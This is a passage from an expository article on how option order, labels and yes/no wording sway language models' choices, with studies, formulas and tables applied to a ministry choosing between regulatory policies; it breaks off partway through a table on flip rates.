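On exams, the effect is now small in most large models, at least in English. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer from A to D and compared accuracy. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst position was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points but left GPT-5.2's unchanged, and in Chinese GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8. DeepSeek-V3.2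 had almost no gap when it reasoned at length. The right answer's letter and place changed together, so it is unclear whether label bias or position bias has shrunk. It is also unclear how far the improvement extends to policy questions, which have no single right answer for reasoning to reach.

### What lies behind a "no"

"Yes" and "no" are labels too. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models leaned towards "no" on moral dilemmas, even when rephrasing the question made "yes" the equivalent answer. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, points out that in a question ending "yes or no", "no" is a word, the last option and a negative verdict. Asking the same question hundreds of times therefore cannot show whether the lean comes from a moral tendency to refuse, the word itself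 or its position.

The first version of the paper, from July 2026, used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from the earlier study. The models rated how acceptable an action was, gave open-ended answers about what they would do, and answered yes-or-no questions. Huang asked both whether the model approved of the action and whether it opposed the action, and listed the answer options in both orders.

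Let $y_a$ be the share of "yes" answers to the approval question and $y_o$ the share to the opposition question. If a model treats the questions as opposites, the two shares add up to 1 whatever its moral views, so

$$d=y_a+y_o-1$$

measures its yes-no bias. A model that always answers "no" gets −1. If $d_1$ is the bias when "yes" comes first and $d_2$ the bias when "no" comes first, then

$$d_1=\underbrace{\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}}_{\text{word}}+\underbrace{\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}}_{\text{place}}.$$

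The pull of the word stays the same when the order changes, and the pull of the place reverses.

Claude Sonnet's bias of −0.32 split into −0.14 for the word "no" and −0.18 for the last place. Claude Haiku's bias of −0.86 split into −0.53 for the word and −0.33 for the place. GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models had almost no bias. Extended reasoning reduced both parts in the two Claude models without eliminating them.

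This still left the word "no" tied to the negative verdict. Huang therefore had the models answer with arbitrary labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and then swapped the labels. The leading models showed almost no pull towards either verdict. Changing the wording typically moved their ratings by only 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the July version, Huang concluded that the models' moral judgments were fairly stable and that the yes-or-no format produced the apparent bias.

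A small bias doesn't prove that a model is robust, however. Huang describes the probability of choosing an action as

$$P=\sigma\left(\frac{\theta\pm m}{s}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $\theta$ is the model's own view, $m$ is the push from the question's form and $s$ is how gradually the choice responds to the view. The sign of $m$ depends on the form of the question. If $\theta$ is far from zero, the model gives the same answer either way and the push goes unnoticed.

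A much larger revision in November 2026, with ten models and 1.35 million answers, found an exception to the July conclusion. Some newer models do have a pull towards one verdict, agreement. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna had a yes-no bias of only −0.08, but with letters in place of the words, it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. That pull fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, when Huang replaced the approve/oppose pair with two fully rewritten questions.

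### Asking whether to adopt a regulation

An official might ask the model, "Should the ministry adopt the licence, yes or no?" A "no" could then reflect the licence's faults, the word "no" or its place at the end. Asking whether the ministry should reject the licence, and printing the answers in both orders, gives four prompts. Suppose the model answers "yes" at these invented rates:

| Question | "Yes or no" | "No or yes" |
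|---|---|---|
| Should the ministry adopt the licence? | 40% | 50% |
| Should the ministry reject the licence? | 30% | 40% |

The usual form of the question shows 40% support for the licence. If a "no" to rejection counts as support, the four prompts give 40%, 70%, 50% and 60%, an average of 55%. The form of the question alone has therefore turned a slight preference for the licence into an apparent preference against it. The bias in the usual order is 0.40 + 0.30 − 1 = −0.30, of which the word "no" contributes −0.20 and its place −0.10.

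This calculation assumes that adopting and rejecting are opposites. A careful adviser who wants more evidence might answer "no" to both questions, and the formula would count that caution as bias. A model may also favour inaction. PsyPost reports that models tended to recommend the status quo when asked whether to legalise a practice that would benefit public health. The ministry could distinguish this tendency from a pull towards "no" by asking whether to keep the current rules, so that "yes" means inaction.

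Evidence from legal texts is hard to interpret. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models to classify legal texts, first by choosing between two neutral options and then by answering yes or no. On 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o chose the second neutral option 1,265 times but answered "no", its equivalent, 2,145 times. When the question became "do you disagree", it answered "no" 1,476 times. Braun concludes that models favour "no" whatever it means, because 1,476 is more than 1,265.

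Answering "no" to "do you disagree" is equivalent to choosing the first option in the neutral question. GPT-4o chose that option 2,129 times, but it answered "no" less often than that. The same is true of the other four models. Under both wordings, the models rejected the proposed description more often than in the neutral question, which suggests a bias towards rejecting the description rather than towards the word "no". Position bias could also explain this, because the neutral question always listed the proposed description first. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

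The ministry can avoid "yes" and "no" by asking what it should do about the licence and having a separate judge classify the reply. When Huang tried this on the dilemmas, 97.5% of 23,035 replies committed to one course of action. Two AI judges from different model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both classified, and never assigned opposite choices to the same reply. Policy advice will probably be harder to classify. For example, a model may recommend a licence only for the largest developers, and the ministry would have to decide beforehand whether that counts as a yes.

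## How model architecture and training produce order effects

Varying the options' labels and positions separately shows which of them changed a model's answer, but not why position matters. Part of the reason is that the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, treats the start of a text differently from the end. Training can strengthen, weaken or reverse this tendency.

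### What the causal mask does to a list

A transformer updates the string of numbers that stands for each token, its *representation*, in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* builds a token's update from a weighted average of the tokens it can draw on. If $Z_{ij}$ scores how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, then token $j$ gets the weight

$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{Z_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{Z_{ik}}}.$$

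The sum stops at $i$ because of the *causal mask*, which lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The mask suits models trained to predict the next token, because a model that could see that token could copy it instead of learning to predict it.

When the ministry lists the licence first and voluntary standards last, the model can use the descriptions of the other three measures when it processes voluntary standards, but not when it processes the licence. Reversing the list has the opposite effect. Only the tokens after the list, including those of the answer, can draw on all four full descriptions. The model therefore represents the same four measures differently in the two orders, even if it has never learned to prefer any position.

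### Why early text gains influence with depth

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out what happens when a model stacks many such layers. From the second layer on, each token draws on earlier tokens that already contain information from the tokens before them, so the start of the text reaches it both directly and through the tokens in between.

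To see the effect in numbers, suppose that each of the four measures is a single token, and that each token spreads its attention evenly over everything it can draw on. The table shows how much of the last token's content comes from each measure:

| Layers | Licence | Reporting | Liability | Voluntary standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
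| Three | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Three, each keeping 80% of the old content | 15% | 12% | 11% | 61% |

In the second layer, the licence receives its own quarter, half of reporting's quarter, a third of liability's and a quarter of voluntary standards', which makes 52%. By the third layer it has 72%, although the attention is still perfectly even. (The last row belongs to a later correction of the theory.)

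The general proof uses the fact that the weights $A_{ij}$ never reach zero. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest weight that any token gives to a token it can draw on. In each layer, at least $(j-1)\varepsilon$ of the influence moves to the tokens before token $j$, and the mask stops it from coming back. After $t$ further layers, the share of any token $j$ other than the first is therefore at most

$$C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^t,$$

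where $C$ is a constant below 1. The bound shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, so in a deep enough network all the influence ends up with the first token, whatever the text is about.

Most models also have a *position encoding*, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. The simplest kind subtracts a fixed amount $m$ from the score for each token of distance, which multiplies the attention weight by $e^{-m}$ per token. A popular alternative, the *rotary* encoding, has a similar but much weaker effect. Both favour nearby text, and the text nearest the answer is the end of the list.

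The mask and the encoding pull in opposite directions. Influence can travel between two tokens that are $x$ places apart by many routes through the layers, and with the simple encoding the total is roughly proportional to

$$\underbrace{\binom{t+x}{x}}_{\text{routes}}\;\underbrace{e^{-xm}}_{\text{weight of each}}.$$

Going one token further back multiplies the number of routes by $(t+x)/x$ and the weight by $e^{-m}$. These balance at

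$$x^*=\frac{t}{e^m-1},$$

which is the distance at which influence peaks. With an $m$ of 0.1, the peak lies about 95 tokens back when $t$ is 10 and about 285 tokens back when $t$ is 30. More layers move the peak towards the start of the text, and a stronger encoding moves it towards the end.

Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the match for an item in a list of eight. The match was equally likely to be anywhere in the list during training, but the networks did better when it came early. This advantage grew with the number of layers, and position encodings reduced it.

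### Why real models do not collapse onto the first token

Large models have dozens of layers, yet their answers plainly depend on more than the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the discrepancy to *residual connections*, which the proof had left out. A real layer adds the result of attention to a token's old representation instead of replacing it. If $\lambda_t$ is the share of new content in layer $t$, influence spreads according to

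$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t A^{(t)},$$

where $I$ stands for leaving every token as it was. The last row of the table uses a $\lambda$ of 0.2. The final token keeps most of its own content, and the licence, at the top of the list, is slightly ahead of the two measures in the middle.

This U-shape is typical of the real models that Herasimchyk and colleagues studied. The causal mask moves influence towards the start, while residual connections and position encodings hold it near the end, leaving the middle with the least influence. Over infinitely many layers, the collapse that Wu and colleagues proved still happens if the shares $\lambda_t$ add up to infinity, as they do when $\lambda$ is constant, but not if their sum is finite. A model with 30 or 80 layers may be far from collapse in either case.

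The corrected theory fits well. Using ten open models and several collections of text, the researchers measured how strongly each token in a passage affected the prediction of the next word. They then calculated how far the predicted influence would have to move, on average, to match the measured influence. The distance was 62% of the passage length for the theory without residual connections and 9% for the corrected theory. The researchers had estimated $\lambda_t$ without using the influence measurements. The main tests used passages of 256 tokens, about the length of a short policy question, so the U-shape is not confined to very long documents.

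### One memory task, several architectures

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch on a memory test. Each model read a list of 64 nouns and had to repeat all of them, in any order, so no position was more useful than another. Versions of GPT-2 and Llama learned to recall nearly everything, but they tended to start from the beginning of the list.

A recurrent network, which processes one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, also showed strong primacy. T5 did not, and was about equally likely to start its recall anywhere in the list. Its encoder has no causal mask, so every word can draw on every other. This suggests that primacy comes from processing the list in one direction, which the recurrent network does even though it isn't a transformer. But T5 differs from the other models in more than its mask, so the mask may not explain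 the whole difference.

Models trained to recall only the last few words developed recency, while GPT-2 models trained on both this task and full-list recall developed U-shaped recall. Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted the layers in which the first token attracted most of the attention, a pattern called an *attention sink*. This removed the primacy and damaged recall of the full list, but had no significant effect on recall of the last few words.

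### From using information to preferring an option

All this concerns how much a model uses each part of a text, which doesn't reliably indicate which option it will prefer. If the description of the licence mentions its cost, for example, giving that description more influence could count against the licence.

The U-shaped pattern also doesn't fully carry over to choosing among options. Li and colleagues tested the same models on multiple-choice exams and on a task in which one of 20 documents contained the answer. Most models did best on the document task when the right document came at the beginning or the end. On the exams, where the options were much shorter than the documents, they generally did best when the right option came first.

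The direction of the bias can change within one model. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), gpt-5-mini favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated a verdict openly. It favoured the last by 12.9 points in a forced choice and by up to 23.3 points in a yes-or-no question. The architecture was the same each time, so architecture alone can't determine the direction.

### What models learn from examples and rewards

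Training can teach a model to favour almost any position. When Wu and colleagues always put the match in the same place during training, networks with a position encoding learned to favour that place, whether it was the first, the middle or the last. When the match was always either first or last, the bias was U-shaped, favouring both ends over the middle. Nobody knows how strong such patterns are in the ordinary text that large models learn from.

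Examples in a prompt can create a bias without further training. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models favoured the most common answer among the examples and the answers in the most recent ones. A ministry that shows a model five past decisions, each with the adopted measure listed first, may lead it to favour whichever option is listed first.

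When Li and colleagues put five solved questions before each exam question, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions of the right answer rose from 15.3 to 56.9 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B. The gap rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 and barely changed for GPT-5.2. The cause is unclear. The researchers suggest in one place that the example answers may have been spread unevenly across the letters, and in another that an even spread made the bias worse, but they did not vary the letters to find out.

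Order effects may also come from the *reward model*, a second model that developers often use to score a chatbot's replies during training. Developers adjust the chatbot until its replies score higher. If the reward model gives higher scores to replies that name the first option, the chatbot could learn to name it more often.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found position bias in all five reward models they tested. In one test, the prompt listed four possible answers in a plain sentence, without letters, so label bias can't explain the result. Four of the reward models identified the right answer more often when it came first than when it came last. The fifth, an older one called DeBERTa, did the opposite. The gap between first and last place depended heavily on the subject:

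| Reward model | School mathematics | Broad exam |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.2 points | 19.1 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 24.3 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 18.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 4.4 points | 3.3 points |

Skywork-Llama-8B led a public ranking of reward models at the time, so a good overall score does not rule out a large bias in one subject. DeBERTa is the only one of the five models without a causal mask. This fits the theory that the mask favours early text, but DeBERTa is a single case and was also trained differently. Fein and colleagues did not test whether chatbots pick up the bias from the reward models used to train them.

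### Do models copy people?

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so their order effects might simply be human ones. Candidates often gain a little from being listed first on a ballot, which is why some US states rotate the names. In surveys the direction varies. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people answering written surveys favoured the options at the top. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) cites other work in which people favoured the last options more often than the first, with generally modest effects. Both findings may be right, because people who hear the options read aloud probably remember the last ones best. Question order also matters. In an American poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore, discussed in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026),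 it moved the answers by up to eight percentage points.

If models had inherited these habits from people, their order effects should be similar in size and appear in similar places. The evidence is mostly against this. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, the small model Phi-3-mini answered survey questions with the response scale printed in both directions. Reversing the scale shifted its average answer substantially, by about a fifth of the scale, towards the later options. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated with models an earlier experiment on people that presented either a man or a woman first. The order had no significant effect on the human participants but a large effect on both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the effect on the models varied by profession.

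Tjuatja and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They reversed the options in 271 opinion questions from a US survey panel and put each version to nine models 50 times. Three Llama 2 models trained only to predict text shifted their answers in the direction the paper treats as human. Four models with further training shifted the opposite way, and the other two showed no significant change.

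These directions are doubtful, however. The score is the number of "d" answers in the reversed version minus the number of "a" answers in the original. A model that always picked the top option would score zero or below, depending on whether the researchers had first converted the letters back to the original options, yet the paper treats a positive score as the human-like pull towards the top.

Models differ from people more clearly in their response to changes that people ignore. Typos and scrambled letters significantly changed the answers of all nine models in the study, and no model followed the human pattern on all five survey biases. Those models date from 2023, but newer models also differ from one another in the direction of their bias. People tend to agree with survey statements, whereas *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that some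 models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Human habits may still influence models through the training text, but they poorly predict what a particular model will do.

### The effect of size and reasoning

The exam results of Li and colleagues show how much larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduce position bias. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for the right answer. The number in a Qwen model's name is the model's size in billions of *parameters*, the values that training adjusts.

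| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Arabic, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that size greatly reduces position bias. The smallest model has the largest gap when it answers directly in English, but the gap does not consistently shrink as the other models get larger. Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, which is about a thirtieth of its size, and DeepSeek-V4 has a larger gap than its smaller predecessor.

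Step-by-step reasoning has a more consistent effect. It narrowed the gap in every Qwen model, although it slightly widened the small gap in DeepSeek-V3.2. It also protects less against order effects outside English. Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic. The Arabic test had only about 1,400 questions, so chance could explain a gap of a point or two, but not one of 29.5. A ministry that works in Arabic or Japanese can't rely on tests done in English.

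Reasoning may help partly because the model writes it after reading the whole list, so it can discuss the licence with the other three measures in view. The causal mask prevented this when the model first processed the licence. Li and colleagues found some support for this explanation in the document task. They examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning than without. In about two thirds of them, the gain came from comparing conflicting documents or picking out the most relevant one.

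When two policies are about equally good, a careful comparison may find little difference between them, and reasoning models still change some of these choices when the options are reordered.

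## Near-ties, indifference and reversed preferences

Suppose the ministry narrows its list to the licence and strict liability, and the model picks whichever comes first. The model may have no preference between the two and default to the first option because the question does not allow a tie. Or it may slightly prefer liability, but have a position bias strong enough to override that preference. The answers are identical in both cases, but in the second, the model recommends the policy it prefers less whenever the licence comes first.

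### Picking "A" to express indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that order effects are mostly a way of expressing indifference. To test whether language models have consistent values, they gave 23 models forced choices between two outcomes, labelled A and B, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and combined the answers.

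They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the gap between the two averages by the combined spread:

$$z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, so two options with equal average utilities each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If one set of utilities also predicts choices it was not fitted to, the preferences are fairly consistent.

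Larger models usually chose the same outcome in both orders. When they had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" both times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret these answers as placeholders, because a model with no preference still has to answer, and it can do so by always answering "A" as well as by choosing at random.

To test this, they fitted the utilities with and without combining the answers from the two orders. If a model answers "A" in both orders, combining them gives an even split, which is how indifference should look. Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to the combined answers predicted the held-out choices markedly better.

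They also give an example in which GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money:

| Sum offered | Choice when the money is option A | Choice when the car is option A |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Car | Car |
| $3,000 | Money | Car |
| $10,000 | Money | Money |

The order of the options determined GPT-4o's choice only when the sum was $3,000. The model made a clear choice at higher and lower sums, so it was responding to the options as well as to the letters labeling them.

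### Why a hidden preference fits the same evidence

These results don't show that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000. The same table would result if being option A added a small, fixed bonus to an outcome's utility. GPT-4o would then choose option A whenever the two outcomes' utilities differed by less than the bonus, and the better outcome otherwise. This would also explain the better fit. Answers from a single order make option A look like the outright winner, while an even split is closer to the truth whether the real gap is zero or just small.

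Testing sums of money in smaller steps could separate the two explanations. If GPT-4o prefers more money to less, it can be exactly indifferent between the car and at most one sum. If it answered "A" in both orders at $3,000, $3,500 and $4,000, indifference could not explain all three results. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and some use it to argue that two options can be hard to compare without being equally good. The ministry could run the same test by making the licence slightly cheaper. If the model was indifferent before, it should now recommend the licence in both orders.

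In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a series of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models compare each version with 30 fixed outcomes, ten times in each order, at a temperature of zero. Improving an outcome should never make a model choose it less often. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the series met that standard. GPT-5.4 with reasoning met it in 58.6% of series, even though it picked the better of two versions 99.4% of the time when shown them side by side.

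Neither explanation accounts well for these failures. Under a fixed placeholder or a fixed bonus, an improving outcome would lose in both orders, then win in one, then win in both, so its share would rise from 0% to 50% to 100% and never fall. The test is strict, since a dip of one answer in 20 counts as a failure, and most series came close to a steady trend. Still, some comparisons between unlike outcomes seem to shift for reasons that have little to do with indifference or a fixed bonus.

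Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, raising the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%, but GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning.

### Letting the model decline to choose

If forced choices hide indifference, models should often decline to choose when they are allowed to. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as privacy and truthfulness, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". These two answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of responses, depending on the model.

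The researchers then checked how well each model's ranking of the values predicted its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once the model could decline to compare values. Many of the earlier forced answers therefore probably carried little information. This supports the indifference account only indirectly. A direct test would check whether the pairs a model calls equal are the same pairs whose ranking flips when the option order changes.

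A preference that depends on a missing fact is also different from indifference. A model may prefer the licence if the regulator has the staff to run it, and liability if it doesn't. If an official forces a choice without mentioning staff, the answer will look like a near-tie, when the model only lacked a fact that the ministry could have supplied.

### Robust and fragile preferences

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, offer a way to detect a preference that order has hidden. They ask about a pair equally often in both orders, at a temperature of zero and again at a temperature of 1, and look at how often option $a$ wins overall:

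| | Share for $a$ at temperature 0 | Share for $a$ at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for $a$ | About 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile preference for $a$ | About 50% | Above 50% |
| Indifference | About 50% | 50% |

At a temperature of zero, a fragile preference and indifference look the same. In both cases, the model picks whichever option is in the favored position, so each option wins once when the pair is shown in both orders. At a temperature of 1, the added randomness gives the preferred option a chance to win from the other position.

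Yin and colleagues illustrate this with two options, $a$ with a utility of 5 and $b$ with a utility of 5.1, and a bonus of 0.2 for being first. Without any noise, $a$ wins when it comes first, by 5.2 to 5.1, and $b$ wins when it comes first, by 5.3 to 5. Now add noise to the first option's utility, drawn evenly from between −0.4 and 0.4. When $a$ comes first, it wins unless the noise is below −0.1, which gives it a probability of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. When $b$ comes first, it wins unless the noise is below −0.3, which gives it 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. Over both orders, $b$ wins

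$$\frac{(1-0.625)+0.875}{2}=62.5\%$$

of the time. The preference for $b$ was there all along, and at a temperature of zero the bonus hid it completely.

Real models apply temperature by dividing their scores by it, which makes detection harder than the example suggests. With the same numbers as scores, the share for $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{0.3}{T}\right)+\sigma\!\left(\frac{-0.1}{T}\right)\right],$$

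where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This gives 50% at a temperature of 0.01, 61% at 0.1 and only 52.5% at 1. Too little randomness hides the preference and too much drowns it. Telling 52.5% from an even split takes about 1,600 answers, and nobody knows the best temperature for a given pair in advance.

### What the experiments found

Yin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all from 2024. The models chose wall colours for a child's room and compared résumés for four professions, with the options sorted into four tiers of quality. The researchers picked pairs in which neither option won consistently, so the results apply to near-ties, not to comparisons in general. At a temperature of zero, every model chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every colour tier.

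The models then compared each pair 600 times at a temperature of 1. They showed a statistically significant preference in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and tier for colours, and in 5 of the 12 for résumés. Most preferences were slight, with the favourite winning 54% to 57% of the time, but a few were larger. Llama 3 8B, for example, chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it had almost always chosen the second colour in that tier, so it recommended burgundy whenever burgundy came second. This is the clearest kind of case in which order makes a model choose the option it otherwise ranks lower.

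The results for the remaining pairs do not prove indifference. In the main résumé test, GPT-4o-mini chose the first of two top-tier résumés every time, even at a temperature of 1. Across both orders, each résumé therefore gets exactly half of the answers, whatever the model's preference. An even split can thus mean that position bias is strong enough to hide a preference at this temperature. Also, no finite number of answers can establish a share of exactly 50%, so further testing will probably show that more of the "indifferent" pairs are fragile.

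### How the pull changes with the quality of the options

The direction of the bias depended on how good the options were. The table gives the first-shown share at a temperature of 1, and includes a later repeat of the colour test on Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Model and task | Best tier | Second | Third | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
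| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

Every model favoured the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. The colour results come from a single pair per model and tier, and the harsh colours also tended to be dark. The pattern is more convincing because the résumés, which cover four professions, also show it.

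If models chose the first option only because they had no preference, it shouldn't matter whether both options are good or both are bad. Yin and colleagues suggest that models may judge each option against an implicit standard, inflating those above it and penalising those below it. They concede that this does not explain the results with three options. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one of three plain colours, and Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle one of three harsh colours 83% of the time. Given three fair colours, Llama 3 8B chose the first and the last equally often and never chose the middle one. If this carries over to policy, adding incident reporting to the ministry's shortlist of two could change which position has the advantage.

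Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, found a related contrast in 20 models that chose between two people using documents about them. For good outcomes, such as a promotion, a university place or a loan, the models picked the first-listed person 57.2% of the time. For bad outcomes, such as a layoff or an eviction, the effect was much weaker or absent. A simple tendency to name the first person would have appeared in both cases. Perhaps the models also judged the first document slightly stronger, which would make them less likely to choose that person for a layoff and offset the tendency.

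Rozado showed each pair of documents twice in the same order, swapping only the genders, so there is no flip rate. Luck is unlikely to explain why the better document came first more often. Even if every model saw the same 600 pairs of documents for the favourable choices, a share of 57.2% would be 3.5 standard errors above half.

### Closely matched options in newer models

If position acts like a bonus, it can change a choice only when the gap between the options is smaller than the bonus. Consistent with this, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites Shi and colleagues for the finding that position bias is strongest when the two answers being graded are close in quality. Even an irrational preference can widen the gap. Claude 3 Haiku had much stronger preferences for some names than others, choosing "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris"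 in 82 of 128 comparisons. Yin and colleagues think these preferences explain why, with three options, its position bias was weaker for résumés than for colours.

Exams can make position bias look smaller than it is. On questions a model can answer correctly, it rates the right answer too far above the others for position to matter. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) makes this argument about standard multiple-choice tests. A model with a near-perfect exam score may still change its choice between two policies it rates almost equally when their order changes.

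Lech Mazur's (2026) benchmark asks each model to compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, then compare them again with the order swapped. In the first results, from April 2026, the median model switched its choice of story in 45% of the pairs for which it gave a decisive answer, and models picked the first-shown story 63% of the time on average. Across 36 models, the average first-shown share is 64.3% and the median switch rate is 41.3%, with wide differences between models. A single model with those two figures would pick the first-shown story both times in about 35% of pairs and the second-shown story both times in about 6%.

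Some reasoning models were among those that flipped most. GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, had the highest flip rate in the April results at 66%. A model that tossed a fair coin for every answer would flip in only half of the pairs, so random variation cannot account for that figure. Reasoning reduced the effect on exams, where questions have right answers. When two stories are nearly identical, there may be no better one to find, and the order can then determine the choice however long the model reasons.

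Mazur's pairs are much closer than most pairs of policies, so a ministry should expect fewer than 41% of its own comparisons to flip. But a model can have a firm preference even when there is no right answer. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two numbers, baby names or invented city names they preferred. They used 200 pairs of each kind, in both orders, with 50 wordings of the question. All five models picked the larger number between 70% and 79% of the time, though there is no good reason to prefer one number to another. A model may likewise have a firm preference between two policies that experts consider equally good.

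Position bias also varied with the subject. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first-listed option 82% of the time for names and 63% for numbers. GPT-5 Mini was close to an even split on both, at 51% and 48%, but chose the first-listed city only 39% of the time. A model's position bias on stories or names is therefore a poor guide to its bias on policies, so a ministry has to test the kind of question it plans to ask.

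### Advice on two close policies

An official who asks the AI only once gets a confident case for the licence and cannot tell that the AI would have ranked liability first if the options had been reversed. If the official does discover the reversal, the right response depends on its cause.

If the model is indifferent between the policies, the ministry loses nothing, by the model's own ranking, by following its recommendation. But the recommendation is not a reason for choosing the licence. The model has in effect ranked the policies equally, so the ministry can choose between them on grounds that the question left out, such as which policy its regulator could enforce with its current staff.

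A fragile preference requires more testing, because the model does rank one policy higher but a single answer can favour the other. Asking many times in both orders at a temperature above zero may reveal which policy it prefers. Under the bonus account, the loss from following the wrong answer, measured in the model's scores, can't exceed the size of the bonus. But two policies with nearly equal scores may have very different consequences for the companies and the public, especially if the model has overlooked something important about one of them.

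The official can learn more by allowing the answers "equal" and "depends". The first can indicate indifference, and the second may reveal a missing fact. The official can also improve one policy to test how close the two are. If the model recommends the licence in both orders once it is slightly cheaper, the two policies were very close. If the model still picks whichever policy comes first when the licence is much cheaper, the order is overriding a difference that the ministry would care about.

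## How far order changes choices between policies

Order can decide a close choice between wall colours, résumés or lightly edited stories. Two large tests from 2026 bear directly on how often it decides choices between policies. In one, models answered as ordinary citizens comparing real policy proposals. In the other, they advised governments on nuclear weapons.

### Proposals from Chile, France and Brazil

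Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used choices between proposals that 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians had made on public websites, 20 per person. The Chilean proposals came from the 2019 political agenda, and the French and Brazilian ones from the 2022 presidential elections. The researchers gave a model each person's age, sex and, usually, political position, and told it to pick proposal A or B as that person would, without explaining the choice or declaring a tie.

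The order tests used three mid-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning and set the temperature to zero. They then swapped the two proposals, with A still at the top, and counted the choices that changed. The table gives these flip rates with the person's political position in the prompt and, after the slash, without it:

| Model | Chile | France | Brazil |
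|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-12B | 22.1% / 16.6% | 21.2% / 12.3% | 28.4% / 17.6% |
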